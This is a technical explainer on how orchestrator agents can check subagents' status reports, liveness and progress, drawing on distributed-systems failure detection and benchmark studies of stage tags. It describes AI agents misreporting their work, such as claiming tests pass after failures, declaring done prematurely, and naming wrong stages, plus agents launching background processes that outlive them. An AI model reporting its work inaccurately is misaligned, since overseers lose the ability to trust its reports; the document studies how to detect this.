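# Relying on other agents' status reports in multi-agent systems

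## What a status report is and what it can show

A status report is any statement an agent writes about its own liveness (whether it is running and can still take steps), progress, completion, confidence or safety. An agent is a program that acts over many steps towards a goal, today usually a large language model running in a loop with tools such as a shell, a browser or a database client. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a piece of work and exchange messages about it. Commonly, one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the work, assigns the pieces to subagents and chooses the next step based on what they send back. Much of what they send back is status reports, such as "still working", "halfway done" or "finished".

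Orchestrators rely on status reports because delegating work is meant to spare them the details. An orchestrator that read every file and log its subagents read would gain little from having subagents. It therefore gets a summary, and the agent whose work the summary describes has the most influence over it.

### From a sentence to a deployment

Suppose an online shop rounds some invoices incorrectly. An orchestrator receives a request to fix the bug and deploy the fix. It assigns the fix to one subagent (the fixer) and the deployment to another (the deployer). Each model has a runtime, the ordinary software that calls the model, runs its tools, keeps a transcript of messages and tool results, and stops the loop.

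The fixer edits two files and runs the tests, and three fail. It edits again, does not rerun the tests, and writes that the rounding is fixed and all tests pass. That message contains no tool call, so the runtime treats it as the final answer and ends the loop. Wrapper code marks the task as completed and forwards the message. The orchestrator's model receives the status and the message, neither of which includes the three failures. It calls the deployer, and a few minutes later the shop is sending out invoices from untested code.

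Nothing crashed, and evidence against the claim was available throughout. The fixer's transcript shows a failed test run and no later run. Anyone with access to the environment state (what the files, databases and services contain, regardless of what an agent writes about them) could also have rerun the tests. The system gave the orchestrator neither the transcript nor access to the environment state.

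### Five claims, five kinds of fact

A single status message can make several claims that need different evidence. For example, "I am running" is true if the agent's process exists and can still take steps towards its goal. The runtime or the operating system can observe the process from outside. The agent's message shows only that the agent was running when it generated the message, and if it later crashes, it can't send a correction.

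"I am this far" needs a list of steps before any fact can make it true. If the fixer reports 60%, there may be no 60% in the world to compare it with. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, avoid the problem by asking the agent for a stage: gathering information, ready to act, something changed but work remaining, or complete. They then replay the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read off the true stage before they look at the agent's answer. (Even so, the environment cannot separate the first two stages, since nothing has changed yet in either, and they accept both answers there.)

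"I am done" is true if the goal holds in the environment. For the fixer, that means the shop now rounds invoices correctly. Passing the existing tests is not enough to show this, and the fixer having stopped shows even less. Anyone who can run the code can check most of it, if someone has written down what correct rounding is.

A single outcome cannot show whether an agent's "I am 90% sure" is accurate, because an honest 90% is compatible with both success and failure. Someone outside the agent can check such claims over many tasks by logging each stated confidence next to the result and seeing whether about nine in ten of the 90% claims were right.

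The claim "I stayed within my limits" covers every action the agent took, so one violation makes it false. That violation may leave no trace in the final state of the environment. For example, a deployer that read a customer's private data and changed nothing leaves the database exactly as it was. Checking the claim requires a complete record of the agent's actions, kept by the runtime or by the services the agent accessed. The agent's own account is a poor substitute because it might omit the violation.

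### Who writes the status field

A status field with a fixed set of values may rest on nothing more than a sentence the agent wrote, even though the field looks more official to the orchestrator. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks to find out what ends the agent's loop in each. In 13 of them, the runtime acts on a signal that the model generates. Three compute the decision from structured state or a counter, and the documentation for the last was inconclusive. The survey includes several of the best-known kits, but the frameworks were chosen for coverage rather than sampled, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate for agent software at large.

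The signals differ in who writes them and in how much they establish:

| Signal | Who writes it | What it establishes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Completion marker in the text (CAMEL) | The model | The model generated the marker |
| A turn without a tool call (OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK) | The model, by omission | The model wrote text and did not act |
| A "done" tool (smolagents, Google ADK) | The model | The model called the tool |
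| Cap on steps (Semantic Kernel) | The runtime | The counter ran out |
| Task state in A2A | Server code around the agent | That code reached the line that sets the state |
| Task status in MCP | The server that runs the tool | The request ended, with or without a protocol error |
| Error flag on an MCP tool result | The server or the tool's own code | The tool did or did not signal an error |

A call to a "done" tool is no more evidence that a task is finished than a marker in the text, though its structure makes it look more reliable. Wang and colleagues show a run from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, in which the agent had to bring a phone's data speed to at least 200 Mbps. The model called `done()` when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the runtime stopped.

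The second row of the table is the easiest to overlook, because the model need not claim anything. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to `FINISHED`, which the source code defines as having completed the current task. The same code has a separate status, `STUCK`, for an agent that cannot proceed. If the fixer stopped halfway to ask which rounding rule the shop uses, an orchestrator reading only the status would find a finished job. How often this matters depends on the agent. In a trial with eight models on twelve scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues found that 45.5% of runs stalled under the no-tool-call rule because the agent wrote text at a point that called for action. Requiring a marker did not rescue matters: that configuration completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks, and 22.7% of its runs stopped because the marker was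 missing. (The marker configuration also carried extra instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.)

Two protocols now carry status between separately built systems. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, standardizes how one agent delegates work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how an agent uses a tool or data source. If the fixer belongs to another company, the orchestrator probably reaches it through one of them.

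A2A's current version, 1.0, dates from March 2026 and has nine task states, which Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, sorts by what the client can do next. Submitted and working are active states. Two more mean that the agent is waiting for input or for authorization, and four are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. The ninth is a placeholder for "unspecified". Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines completed as meaning that the task "has finished successfully", but the sample server that Ghumare prints doesn't check for success. It sets the status to working, calls the agent, wraps whatever comes back as the result, and sets the status to completed. An agent that returned "I could not find the fault" would get the same `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` as one that fixed it. This is teaching code, and a production server can do better, but each developer has to write that code. A third-party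 toolkit, a2akit, works similarly. According to its *Task Lifecycle* documentation, a task fails if the developer's code calls the failure function or if an exception escapes, so a confident wrong answer does not by itself make a task fail.

A2A also treats the remote agent as opaque by design. The client cannot see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan, so it cannot read the transcript that would have exposed the fixer. The client does receive artifacts, which the protocol keeps separate from messages. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines artifacts as the task's outputs. An orchestrator can therefore test the artifact, here the changed code, without relying on the accompanying message.

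More recently, MCP's maintainers moved tasks out of the experimental core and into an extension, with the specification of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can answer a slow tool call with a task handle, and the client then polls for the status: working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, "failed" is only for errors in JSON-RPC, the message format that the protocol runs on. If a tool runs and returns an error, the task counts as completed, and a flag called `isError` is set to true in the result. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, describes this as a clearer separation of protocol errors from task errors. That is reasonable protocol design, but anyone who reads only the status field can mistake a failed task for a successful one. If the deployer starts a rollout through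 an MCP tool, the rollout aborts, and the tool returns its error properly, the status is still `completed`. The code that consumes the status has to open the result and check the flag, and even a false flag means only that the tool signalled no error.

An MCP server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it doesn't have to stop the work, and the task can still end as completed. An orchestrator that cancels a bad rollout and receives the acknowledgement therefore knows only that the server received the request.

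The free-text field also deserves some suspicion. An MCP task may include a `statusMessage`, which the client may show to the user or pass to a model. If the tool runs an agent, the agent's own text can enter the orchestrator's context through that field, alongside timestamps and a status that ordinary code wrote.

### Reaching an end state and being right

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make a distinction that helps describe what went wrong in the shop. A coordination contract guarantees that an agent followed the agreed procedure and reached a declared end state, while a verification contract would guarantee that the output is correct and sufficient. They argue that orchestration software deliberately provides a coordination contract, and that problems start when someone downstream mistakes it for a verification contract.

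Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of a short function that counts a session as complete when the output contains the word `COMPLETE`, no tasks remain open, and at least two confirmations have come in. The confirmations are no safeguard if they come from the agent that made the claim, because a mistaken agent can repeat itself indefinitely. A second function accepts a change if the text "tests: pass" appears in the agent's output. The fixer's message would satisfy a check like this even if no test had passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this format validation, as opposed to content validation.

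The paper is conceptual, with no experiments and only schematic code, so it cannot show how common the pattern is or how much damage it does. The framework survey and the A2A sample at least confirm that real software is structured the same way.

The paper's larger argument is more open to dispute. It holds that adding automated checks does not close the gap and can widen it, because hurried reviewers see that the checks passed and stop reading the code. That follows from the paper's definition of verification, which requires a responsible person to understand the change. But a test run helps a great deal with the narrower question of whether the shop rounds correctly, as long as the runtime executes it and reads the result directly. Romanchuk and Bondar also note that existing tests can pass and still be insufficient, and that a successful build does not show whether the change is what the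 customer wanted.

### How far to believe "done"

Suppose the orchestrator has no check at all and only the fixer's word. How much that word is worth depends on two numbers. Let $s$ be the share of tasks at which the fixer succeeds, and $f$ the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it also reports every success, then the probability that the work is done, given a report of "done", is

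$$P(\text{done} \mid \text{"done"}) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)f}$$

Suppose the fixer reports a fraction $f = 0.45$ of its failures as completed, a value chosen only for illustration. On easy work, with a success rate of $s = 0.80$, a hundred tasks produce 80 true reports of completion and 9 false ones, so about 90% of the reports are right. On hard work, with $s = 0.35$, they produce 35 true reports and about 29 false ones, so only about 54% are right. The fixer is equally honest in both cases, but it has more failures to misreport on hard work.

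So an average taken over mixed work can mislead. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, about 75% of all "done" reports would be true, which is too low for one kind and far too high for the other. Turning the formula around shows how much honesty a given standard requires. For "done" to be right 95% of the time, the fixer could misreport up to 21% of its failures on the easy work, but under 3% on the hard work. (In practice $f$ may itself change with difficulty, so it is worth measuring separately for each kind of task.)

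The assumption that every success gets reported is also a simplification, because it makes every admission of failure true. Wang and colleagues found recent models that often name an earlier stage after the task is complete. If the fixer reported only half its successes on the easy work, a hundred tasks would give 40 true reports of "done" and 9 false ones, so about 82% of those reports would be true. Reports of unfinished work would lose more accuracy, since 40 of the 51 tasks reported as unfinished would in fact be finished. An orchestrator that sent all 51 back would mostly be repeating finished work.

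Some reports give a score, such as a stated confidence, instead of a yes or no. The usual measure of how well a score separates successes from failures is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. If we treat the fixer's plain "done" in the original example as a score with two values, its AUROC is $1 - f/2$, or about 0.78, on both the easy and the hard work, even though the report deserves 90% trust on the easy work and 54% on the hard work.

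## Checking that another agent is running and not stuck

An orchestrator has to know whether a subagent is still running before it can use any of the subagent's reports. Engineers of distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines cooperate by exchanging messages, faced this problem decades before language models. Their standard tool is the heartbeat, a signal that a process sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. A monitor restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives and treats the process as dead if the timer runs out (a timeout).

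### Slow or dead

The fixer may be silent because it crashed, because its machine is overloaded, or because the network is slow. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied systems with no upper limit on how long a message or a computation step can take. In such a system, no timeout lets a monitor reliably distinguish a crashed process from a slow one, because a slow process might answer just after the timeout expires.

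Chandra and Toueg asked how many mistakes a monitor could make and still be useful. Their failure detector keeps a list of processes it suspects have crashed, and it may add a healthy process by mistake and remove it later. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes, and accuracy limits its mistakes about healthy ones. Either property is easy to get alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none.

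For some purposes, a failure detector doesn't need to be very accurate. If a majority of processes stay healthy, they can agree on a common decision as long as the detector eventually stops suspecting one healthy process, even if it keeps wrongly suspecting the others. Each crashed process must also end up permanently suspected by at least one healthy process.

Most real detectors use timeouts. In Chandra and Toueg's version, every process regularly sends the others a message that it is alive. If no message arrives before the timeout, the receiver suspects that the sender has crashed. If one arrives later, the receiver drops the suspicion and allows the sender more time in future. This works on many practical networks, but where delays can grow without limit, there may be no end to these false suspicions.

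If the detector keeps failing, the processes in their algorithms may never reach a decision, but they never reach conflicting ones. Likewise, a false alarm should only delay an orchestrator's work. But if the orchestrator gives up on a slow deployer and starts a second, the shop may get two rollouts at once. An older system called Isis forced a wrongly suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. An orchestrator can do much the same by stopping the first deployer and revoking its credentials before starting another.

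### How often a timeout is wrong

Take 1,000 agents that each send a heartbeat every 10 seconds. The network loses each heartbeat with probability 1%, independently of the rest, and the monitor declares an agent dead after three misses in a row. The probability of losing three given heartbeats in a row is

$$0.01^3 = 10^{-6}$$

An agent sends 8,640 heartbeats a day, so 1,000 agents produce 8.64 million windows of three heartbeats, and the monitor raises about 9 false alarms a day. Each agent triggers a false alarm about once every 116 days.

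How quickly the monitor detects a crash depends on when it counts a miss. If it counts one as soon as a heartbeat is due and hasn't arrived, the third miss comes 20 to 30 seconds after the crash. If it gives each heartbeat an extra interval to arrive, detection takes 30 to 40 seconds. Waiting for a fourth miss adds another 10 seconds and reduces the false alarms to about one every 12 days across all 1,000 agents.

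These numbers depend heavily on heartbeats being lost independently of one another. Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but after losing one, it has a 10% chance of losing the next. The probability of three misses in a row is then 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, and the monitor raises nearly 800 false alarms a day.

Heartbeat losses can also be correlated across agents. If all 1,000 heartbeats travel over one link that loses either all of them or none, there are still 9 false alarms a day on average, but they come 1,000 at a time, about every 116 days. An orchestrator that replaces every agent it believes dead would then start 1,000 replacements for agents that are still working. Waiting for a fourth missed heartbeat doesn't prevent this if the link is down for several minutes.

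### Asking other machines

If only the path between the monitor and the silent process is faulty, another machine may still be able to reach it. SWIM, a protocol that large clusters use to keep track of their members, builds on this idea and needs no central monitor. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, describe how it works:

1. In each round, member A picks another member, B, and sends it a ping. B should answer with an acknowledgement.
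2. If no answer comes in time, A sends a request to several other members, and each of them pings B.
3. Any of them that gets an answer forwards it to A. A single answer by either route clears B.
4. If the round ends without one, A marks B as suspected and spreads the suspicion through the group.
5. If B is alive and hears of the suspicion, it sends out a message that it is alive, with a higher version number that overrides the suspicion. Only B can raise that number. If the message does not arrive before a further timeout, the group declares B dead.

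The intermediate "suspicious" state keeps a brief fault from having serious consequences. In Serf, a cluster tool that uses the protocol, a node in this state still counts as a member, according to Serf's *Gossip Protocol*.

Indirect probes do not help when the machine raising the alarm is the faulty one. Dadgar and colleagues ran Consul, a cluster tool built on SWIM, on 100 virtual machines and overloaded some of them. One overloaded machine caused some false alarms. Four caused hundreds of false alarms in which one healthy machine declared another healthy machine dead. An overloaded machine reads its messages late, so it misses both the reply to its ping and the later correction, and its false alarms spread.

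Lifeguard reduces SWIM's false alarms by making each member keep a score of its own health. The score worsens when a member doesn't receive expected replies or has to refute suspicions that it has failed, and a member with a worse score waits longer before suspecting others. In tests that paused some of 128 members, Lifeguard cut false alarms to less than 2% of SWIM's level and left the median detection time at about 12.4 seconds, though the slowest detections got slower and members sent 11% more messages. An orchestrator should also check its own health before replacing subagents that look overdue, because if its runtime froze for a minute, all of them will look overdue when it resumes.

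### A live process with stuck work

All of this shows at most that a process responds. The fixer's heartbeat would normally come from its runtime, often from a timer that runs alongside the agent's loop. The timer keeps going even if a call to the model hangs, a test command never returns, or the model keeps making the same useless edit.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe gray failures in Microsoft's Azure cloud and blame them for most cloud incidents. A gray failure occurs when at least one user of a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. In their simplest example, the part of a server that handles requests is stuck, but the part that sends heartbeats still works. In a real case, virtual machines lost their network connections, for example because of a driver bug. A program on the host machine still received their heartbeats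 over a local connection and passed them to the central manager. The manager classed the machines as healthy until customers complained, because the heartbeats didn't travel over the connections that had failed.

Restarting can make matters worse. Because of a bug in how one Azure server reported its resources, the storage manager did not detect that the server was short of capacity. The manager kept sending it data, the server crashed and rebooted, and the manager sent it more. Eventually a failure detector removed the server, which put more load on the others until they failed too. Similarly, if a runtime restarts the fixer with the same task and the same broken tool, the fixer will probably hang again.

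Container platforms such as Kubernetes, which run programs in isolated packages, use separate probes to decide whether to restart a program and whether to send it requests. The platform restarts a program that fails its liveness probe, but if a program fails only its readiness probe, the platform leaves it running and stops sending it requests. A deployer that is waiting for a person to approve a rollout should pass the liveness probe and fail the readiness probe. With only one "healthy" flag, the orchestrator would either kill the deployer and lose its progress or send it work it cannot start.

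A readiness probe for an agent might make a small call to the model service and try each tool the agent needs. This tests the same paths the agent will use in its work, but Huang and colleagues warn that frequent probing can burden a system that is already struggling. The model calls also cost money.

Asking an agent whether it is still working adds little, because a reply shows only that the model can still generate text. If an agent runs a test command that hangs for an hour, the agent's transcript contains the command but no result. The agent can reply "still running the tests", but it has no more information than the orchestrator about whether they will finish.

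A search found no published measurement of how accurately language-model agents report that they are running, waiting or stuck. Wang and colleagues measured reports of task stage, but an agent can report its stage correctly even when it is stuck there.

### Silence that looks normal

The best record of such failures in a working agent is *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), which documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, the agent saved its notes on a finished task in `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file the runtime reserved for its own use. Whenever the file had content, the runtime instructed the model to reply with only an acknowledgement if nothing needed attention, and another component removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages. The user's messages got no visible reply for 13 hours, although every component was working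 as designed.

In another incident, the monitoring script stopped running and stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it. During a nine-hour outage of the message gateway, three alarms failed, one because a quiet-hours filter suppressed it. Wu concludes that an alarm about a failing component must be sent by a route that still works when the component fails.

A monitor of running agents can also miss one that never started. Wu's operator built, tested and registered a new daily job but never added it to the schedule, and a job that never runs writes no error log. A step can also go missing within a single run. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), workflows in LangGraph, a popular agent framework, finished normally with a step missing in 3 of 19 test scenarios. The test was small, and the paper promotes a competing design. To catch either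 fault, the orchestrator needs a list of what should have run.

About 70% of Wu's incidents were found when a person read the assistant's output and noticed something odd. The study covers one system with one operator and includes only failures that the automated checks missed, so the figure can't show how well such checks work in general. Still, it gives some reason to monitor an agent's output as well as its process.

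### Agents that loop, wait or leave an old status behind

A looping agent can look healthier than a hung one because it keeps producing activity. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 6,549 Python repositories of agent applications for loops that can call a model, a tool or another agent indefinitely. The analyser reads the source code, reconstructs each cycle (including those a framework creates without a visible loop), and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle. It flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 repositories, or 0.7% of those searched.

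The most common patterns were retries without a limit (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14). In a virtual assistant from NVIDIA, if the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries. Even capping the fixer's turns does not prevent an endless loop if an outer loop keeps calling the fixer.

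Hou and colleagues found these faults by analysing code, not by observing running agents, so the 0.7% figure doesn't estimate how often deployed agents loop. Their count is also incomplete. The analyser missed seven loops that a comparison with other methods revealed, and the study excludes agents that get stuck in ways that aren't visible in the source code, such as a fixer that alternates between two wrong edits until it reaches its cap.

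*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that deployed agents with access to email, chat and files fell into conversations that consumed resources without end. It also reports that they readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. Such a process may outlive the agent, so stopping the agent's loop is not always enough.

A waiting agent should be treated differently from a stuck one. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for state reports, lets each heartbeat carry a progress counter. If an agent has a task in progress and the counter has not risen for a set time, the server marks the agent as stalled, even though heartbeats still arrive. The rule does not apply to tasks that are waiting for input, approval, another agent or a place in the queue.

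The exemption prevents many false alarms, but if the fixer and the deployer are waiting for each other, both are exempt. An optional maximum duration can catch this deadlock. The counter can also mislead because it comes from the agent's side. If it rises with every step, an agent stuck in a loop appears to be making progress.

A stored task status can also be wrong simply because it keeps the last value anyone wrote. If the fixer crashes while its task is marked `working`, the field can stay that way indefinitely. If the fixer finishes and nothing updates the field, tasks that depend on it wait unnecessarily. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for groups of coding agents that share tasks, labels the feature experimental and lists task coordination among its known limitations. An orchestrator can at least store the time of the last update with each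 status and stop relying on values that are too old.

### Signals of movement, and how they misfire

A monitor gets better evidence from what the agent does than from whether its process responds. Each of the usual signals can still go wrong in both directions:

| Signal of a stuck agent | False alarm | Missed case |
|---|---|---|
| No recent change in environment state | The agent is reading code or running a long test | It rewrites one file forever, or a leftover process keeps writing |
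| Repeated tool calls | The agent is polling a slow job | It words each useless call differently |
| No improvement in a task measure, such as tests passed | A large edit breaks tests before it fixes them | The measure rises but the real goal gets no closer |
| Budget used up (steps, tokens or money) | The task is harder than expected | A hung call uses none of these |
| Expired lease | The agent is slow to renew | A timer renews the lease automatically |

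*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests detecting repeated tool calls by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each action together with its result and looking for a match among recent steps. Including the result prevents a false alarm when the fixer reruns the same tests and gets a different outcome. But if the test output includes the running time, two otherwise identical runs can have different hashes, so the monitor should remove such details before hashing. To detect near-repetition, the guide scores how similar consecutive actions are in meaning and flags scores above 0.95, which risks flagging a careful series of small edits.

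Existing frameworks mostly use simple rules. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), LangGraph limits the number of steps, to 25 by default, and OpenHands checks for five fixed patterns of stagnation. The paper argues that such rules miss loops whose wording varies. Its criticism may be biased because it proposes an alternative, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, but the weakness follows from how the rules work. A step limit also stops agents that are still doing useful work when they reach it.

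Leases reduce the need to tell a slow agent from a dead one. A lease gives an agent a task or resource until a set time, unless the agent renews it. Once the lease expires, the orchestrator can reassign the task without first finding out what happened to the agent. But if a deployment agent freezes partway through a rollout and resumes after its lease expires, it may continue the rollout alongside its replacement. To prevent this, the orchestrator can give each new lease a higher number, and the service that carries out the rollout can reject any command whose lease number is lower than the highest it has seen.

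A lease that a timer renews shows only that the agent is running, as a heartbeat does. If renewal requires new evidence, such as a newly passing test, an agent stuck in a loop will lose its lease, but so will one working properly on a hard bug. The length of the lease therefore has to suit the task. A few minutes may be more than enough for a database query and far too short for a full test run.

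Because every signal can be wrong, it makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) describes accrual detectors, which give each process a changing level of suspicion instead of labeling it alive or dead. One of them uses the arrival times of earlier heartbeats. An orchestrator could stop assigning new work to the fixer at a low level of suspicion, inspect its files and transcript at a higher one, and stop and replace it only when several signals agree.

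The component that monitors agents should not also repair them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up to Wu's study, reports that an audit that applied its own fixes caused three incidents before the operator restricted it to dry runs by default. A separate component can restart the agent, and it should also find and stop any background processes the old agent left running.

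## Reading progress reports while the work is under way

An orchestrator that knows the fixer is running still has to decide whether to wait, send help or reassign the work. To decide, it can ask the fixer how far it has got. Wang and colleagues compared such answers with the actual state of the task at many points, and found that the same model could be right almost every time at one stage and wrong almost every time at another.

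### Four tags and a replay

The first test uses the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, in which a program plays the customer. The tasks and tools are unchanged, but an added instruction requires the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of the four stages. The tags are `NEEDS_INFO` when the agent is gathering information, `READY` when it is about to act, `POST_OBS` when it has changed something but isn't done, and `COMPLETED` when it has finished.

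The scoring program described in the first section replays the conversation to find the right tag before it reads the agent's own tag. The telecom tasks, which include repairing a phone's data connection, have written checks such as a minimum data speed. If all the checks pass, the right tag is `COMPLETED`. If something has changed but a check still fails, the right tag is `POST_OBS`.

Getting the tag right still depends on a person defining "done" correctly. In 20 of the tasks, the agent is supposed to hand the customer over to a human. The first version of the scoring left out that requirement and counted those tasks as complete from the opening message, until an audit found the mistake.

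### Right at both ends and wrong in between

Eleven deployments (a model together with the settings it runs under) attempted all the telecom tasks. Seven tagged at least 93% of the messages that needed a tag. The other four tagged at most 10%, so an orchestrator relying on their tags would have had almost none to read.

Among the deployments that did report, most were right more than 90% of the time before they had changed anything. After that they diverged:

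| Deployment | Correct tags mid-task | Correct tags after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 16% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (JSON wrapper removed) | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | about 54% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (106 tasks) | 94.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (JSON wrapper removed) | 100% | 48.1% |

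In the first five rows, tags are least reliable mid-task, and between 82% and 90% of the readable but wrong tags at that point named a stage the task had already left. For example, the deployer might still report `READY` after moving half of the shop's servers to new code. An orchestrator that relies on this tag may cancel the deployment and start again elsewhere without undoing the partial change.

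A model can tag its early messages almost perfectly and still make the early tag unreliable by using it later. GPT-5.5 correctly tagged 469 of the 472 messages it wrote before anything changed. But it also wrote about 630 messages mid-task, and if its errors split like the group's, about 430 to 500 of those carried a tag meaning that nothing had changed. That tag would then have been right only about half the time. By the same estimate, `COMPLETED` appeared on 50 to 100 mid-task messages, compared with 96 messages where it was true. These proportions depend on how many messages an agent writes at each stage, so they would differ in another system.

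Asking for reports more often doesn't average these errors out, because they tend to fall in the same runs. Among runs with at least two mid-task reports, every mid-task report was wrong in 67% of runs for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, and in 44% for Claude Sonnet 5. The runs where every report was wrong were concentrated in tasks where the phone had several faults to repair, which is where an orchestrator would most want to know how many were left. Accuracy also fell as the mid-task stretch went on, from 21.7% in its first fifth to 7.3% in its last for GPT-5.5.

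The last three deployments in the table have the opposite weakness. They follow the work well but are slow to mark it as finished, and all their wrong tags after completion named an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra never wrote `COMPLETED` after handing a customer over to a human (0 of 18 cases). In other tasks, it never did so before the customer had said something like "it works" (0 of 42). In the remaining 75 cases, where the customer had confirmed the repair, it was right 65 times. Its 48.1% score may therefore largely reflect a stricter standard than the benchmark's, one that requires the customer's confirmation. Wang and colleagues detected confirmations with a list of keywords and don't claim to have shown the cause. They also warn against reading the figures as a ranking, since the deployments ran with different reasoning settings.

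An agent can complete a task even if its progress reports were wrong. In one run, GPT-5.5 repaired the phone although both of its mid-task tags indicated that it hadn't started.

### A score of zero from a model that was right

GPT-6 Astra scores 0% at every stage with the original parser, which requires each reply to end with the tag. Astra put each of its 1,091 replies inside a JSON object (JSON is a text format for structured data), so the message inside ended with the tag, but the full reply ended with JSON punctuation. Wang and colleagues got the figures in the table by removing the wrapper and applying the same parser to the message inside.

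Both scores are useful. The zero is correct for a runtime that has only the strict parser, because that runtime would never receive a usable report. The higher figures describe what the model wrote. A monitor that combines all failures into one error rate can't distinguish parsing failures from model failures, so its operator might replace a model when the fault is in ten lines of parsing code.

It's worth counting unreadable reports separately from missing and wrong ones, and keeping the raw replies. If unreadable reports jump after a model upgrade, the format has probably changed. A partial change is harder to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped only about a third of its replies, so its score fell from 42.3% to 28.6% mid-task without collapsing. Removing a known wrapper before parsing is reasonable, but searching the whole reply for anything resembling a tag is riskier, because an agent may well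 write that it will report `COMPLETED` once the tests pass.

### Moving a meeting

In a natural dialogue, researchers can't choose when a report falls due. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a test of 12 scripted tasks, half about scheduling and half about customer support. Each script has five checkpoints. At four of them, the agent should report its stage: waiting for the user, ready to act, one step done, and finished. At the other one, it should call a tool and report nothing. The conversation before each checkpoint is fixed text, so a model's mistake at one checkpoint can't carry over to the next.

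One example task is to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify all participants. The first tool call has succeeded, so the meeting has moved, but nobody has heard about it. The agent should now say that notifying the participants comes next and attach the tag for unfinished work. It can fail in four ways:

- Acting instead of reporting: it calls the notification tool straight away.
- Omitting the report: it writes that notification comes next, without a tag.
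- Malforming the report: it opens the tag and never closes it.
- Naming the wrong stage: it attaches the tag for a completed task.

Only the last of these gives the orchestrator false information. Acting instead of reporting may even suit the user, since the participants are notified. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this case borders on a question of how an agent should act, and they publish a second score that excludes turns with a tool call. But if the runtime needed the report first, perhaps so that someone could check the new time before the invitations went out, it can no longer get it in time.

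When all four failures are counted, six of the seven original deployments scored 29 to 89 percentage points lower at the three unfinished checkpoints than at the finished one. The most extreme case was a small Qwen model, which reported correctly 97.9% of the time when the task was finished and 2.9% when one step was done. GPT-5.5 was the exception, scoring 54.4% at the finished checkpoint and about the same at the two earliest ones.

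The failures differ from those in τ²-bench, though, where the weakest deployments mostly named the wrong stage. In StageIF, wrong stages lowered scores by at most 13.6 points at any checkpoint, and most of the remaining loss came from omitted reports and premature tool calls. GPT-5.5 shows both patterns to some degree, so the mix of failures can't be a fixed property of a model, and developers would have to measure it in their own pipelines.

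Nine deployments ended their final reply with a marker 99.0% of the time on average when that was their only duty, so an inability to write tags doesn't explain the gap. When they had to report the stage throughout the work, they did so 97.8% of the time at the end but 43.7% of the time before then.

Agents also have difficulty stopping their reports once a task is done. When the user said thanks after the agent had reported completion, seven of nine deployments attached the tag again at least 90% of the time, although no further report was due. An orchestrator that starts the deployer whenever it reads `COMPLETED` could deploy twice, so it should run the deployer only once per task, however often the tag arrives.

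Twelve scripts are a small sample, however many times each one runs, and the originals were in Chinese. An English translation and a separate set of one-step help-desk tasks each showed a clear gap for seven of nine deployments, which makes it less likely that the gap came from the wording of the original scripts.

### Hints, reminders and second questions

At least in StageIF, most misreporting comes from problems in delivering the report, not from losing track of the task. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a line to the prompt that named the true stage, so the model only had to copy it. In the six deployments with a clear gap, this closed at most a sixth of the gap, even at the optimistic end of the confidence interval.

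A reminder placed just before the model's turn did slightly better, with a gain of at most 9.3 points. It reduced omissions at the two checkpoints around an action from 25.4% to 16.6%, but the share of turns where the agent called a tool instead barely changed (48.1% without the reminder, 49.7% with it). Turning on the models' reasoning mode changed scores by between −12.5 and +7.5 points.

Asking again helps when a report is missing, but not when it is wrong. After replies that omitted the tag, models always answered a separate question about the stage, and 98.1% of the 2,654 answers were correct. That figure overstates their ability to identify the stage, because the correct answer was `NEEDS_INFO` in every case, and a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. After reports that an unfinished task was complete, the models answered `COMPLETED` again in all 820 follow-ups.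 Deleting the earlier wrong tag from the conversation raised the share of correct answers to at most 0.6%.

### Reports that change while the task stands still

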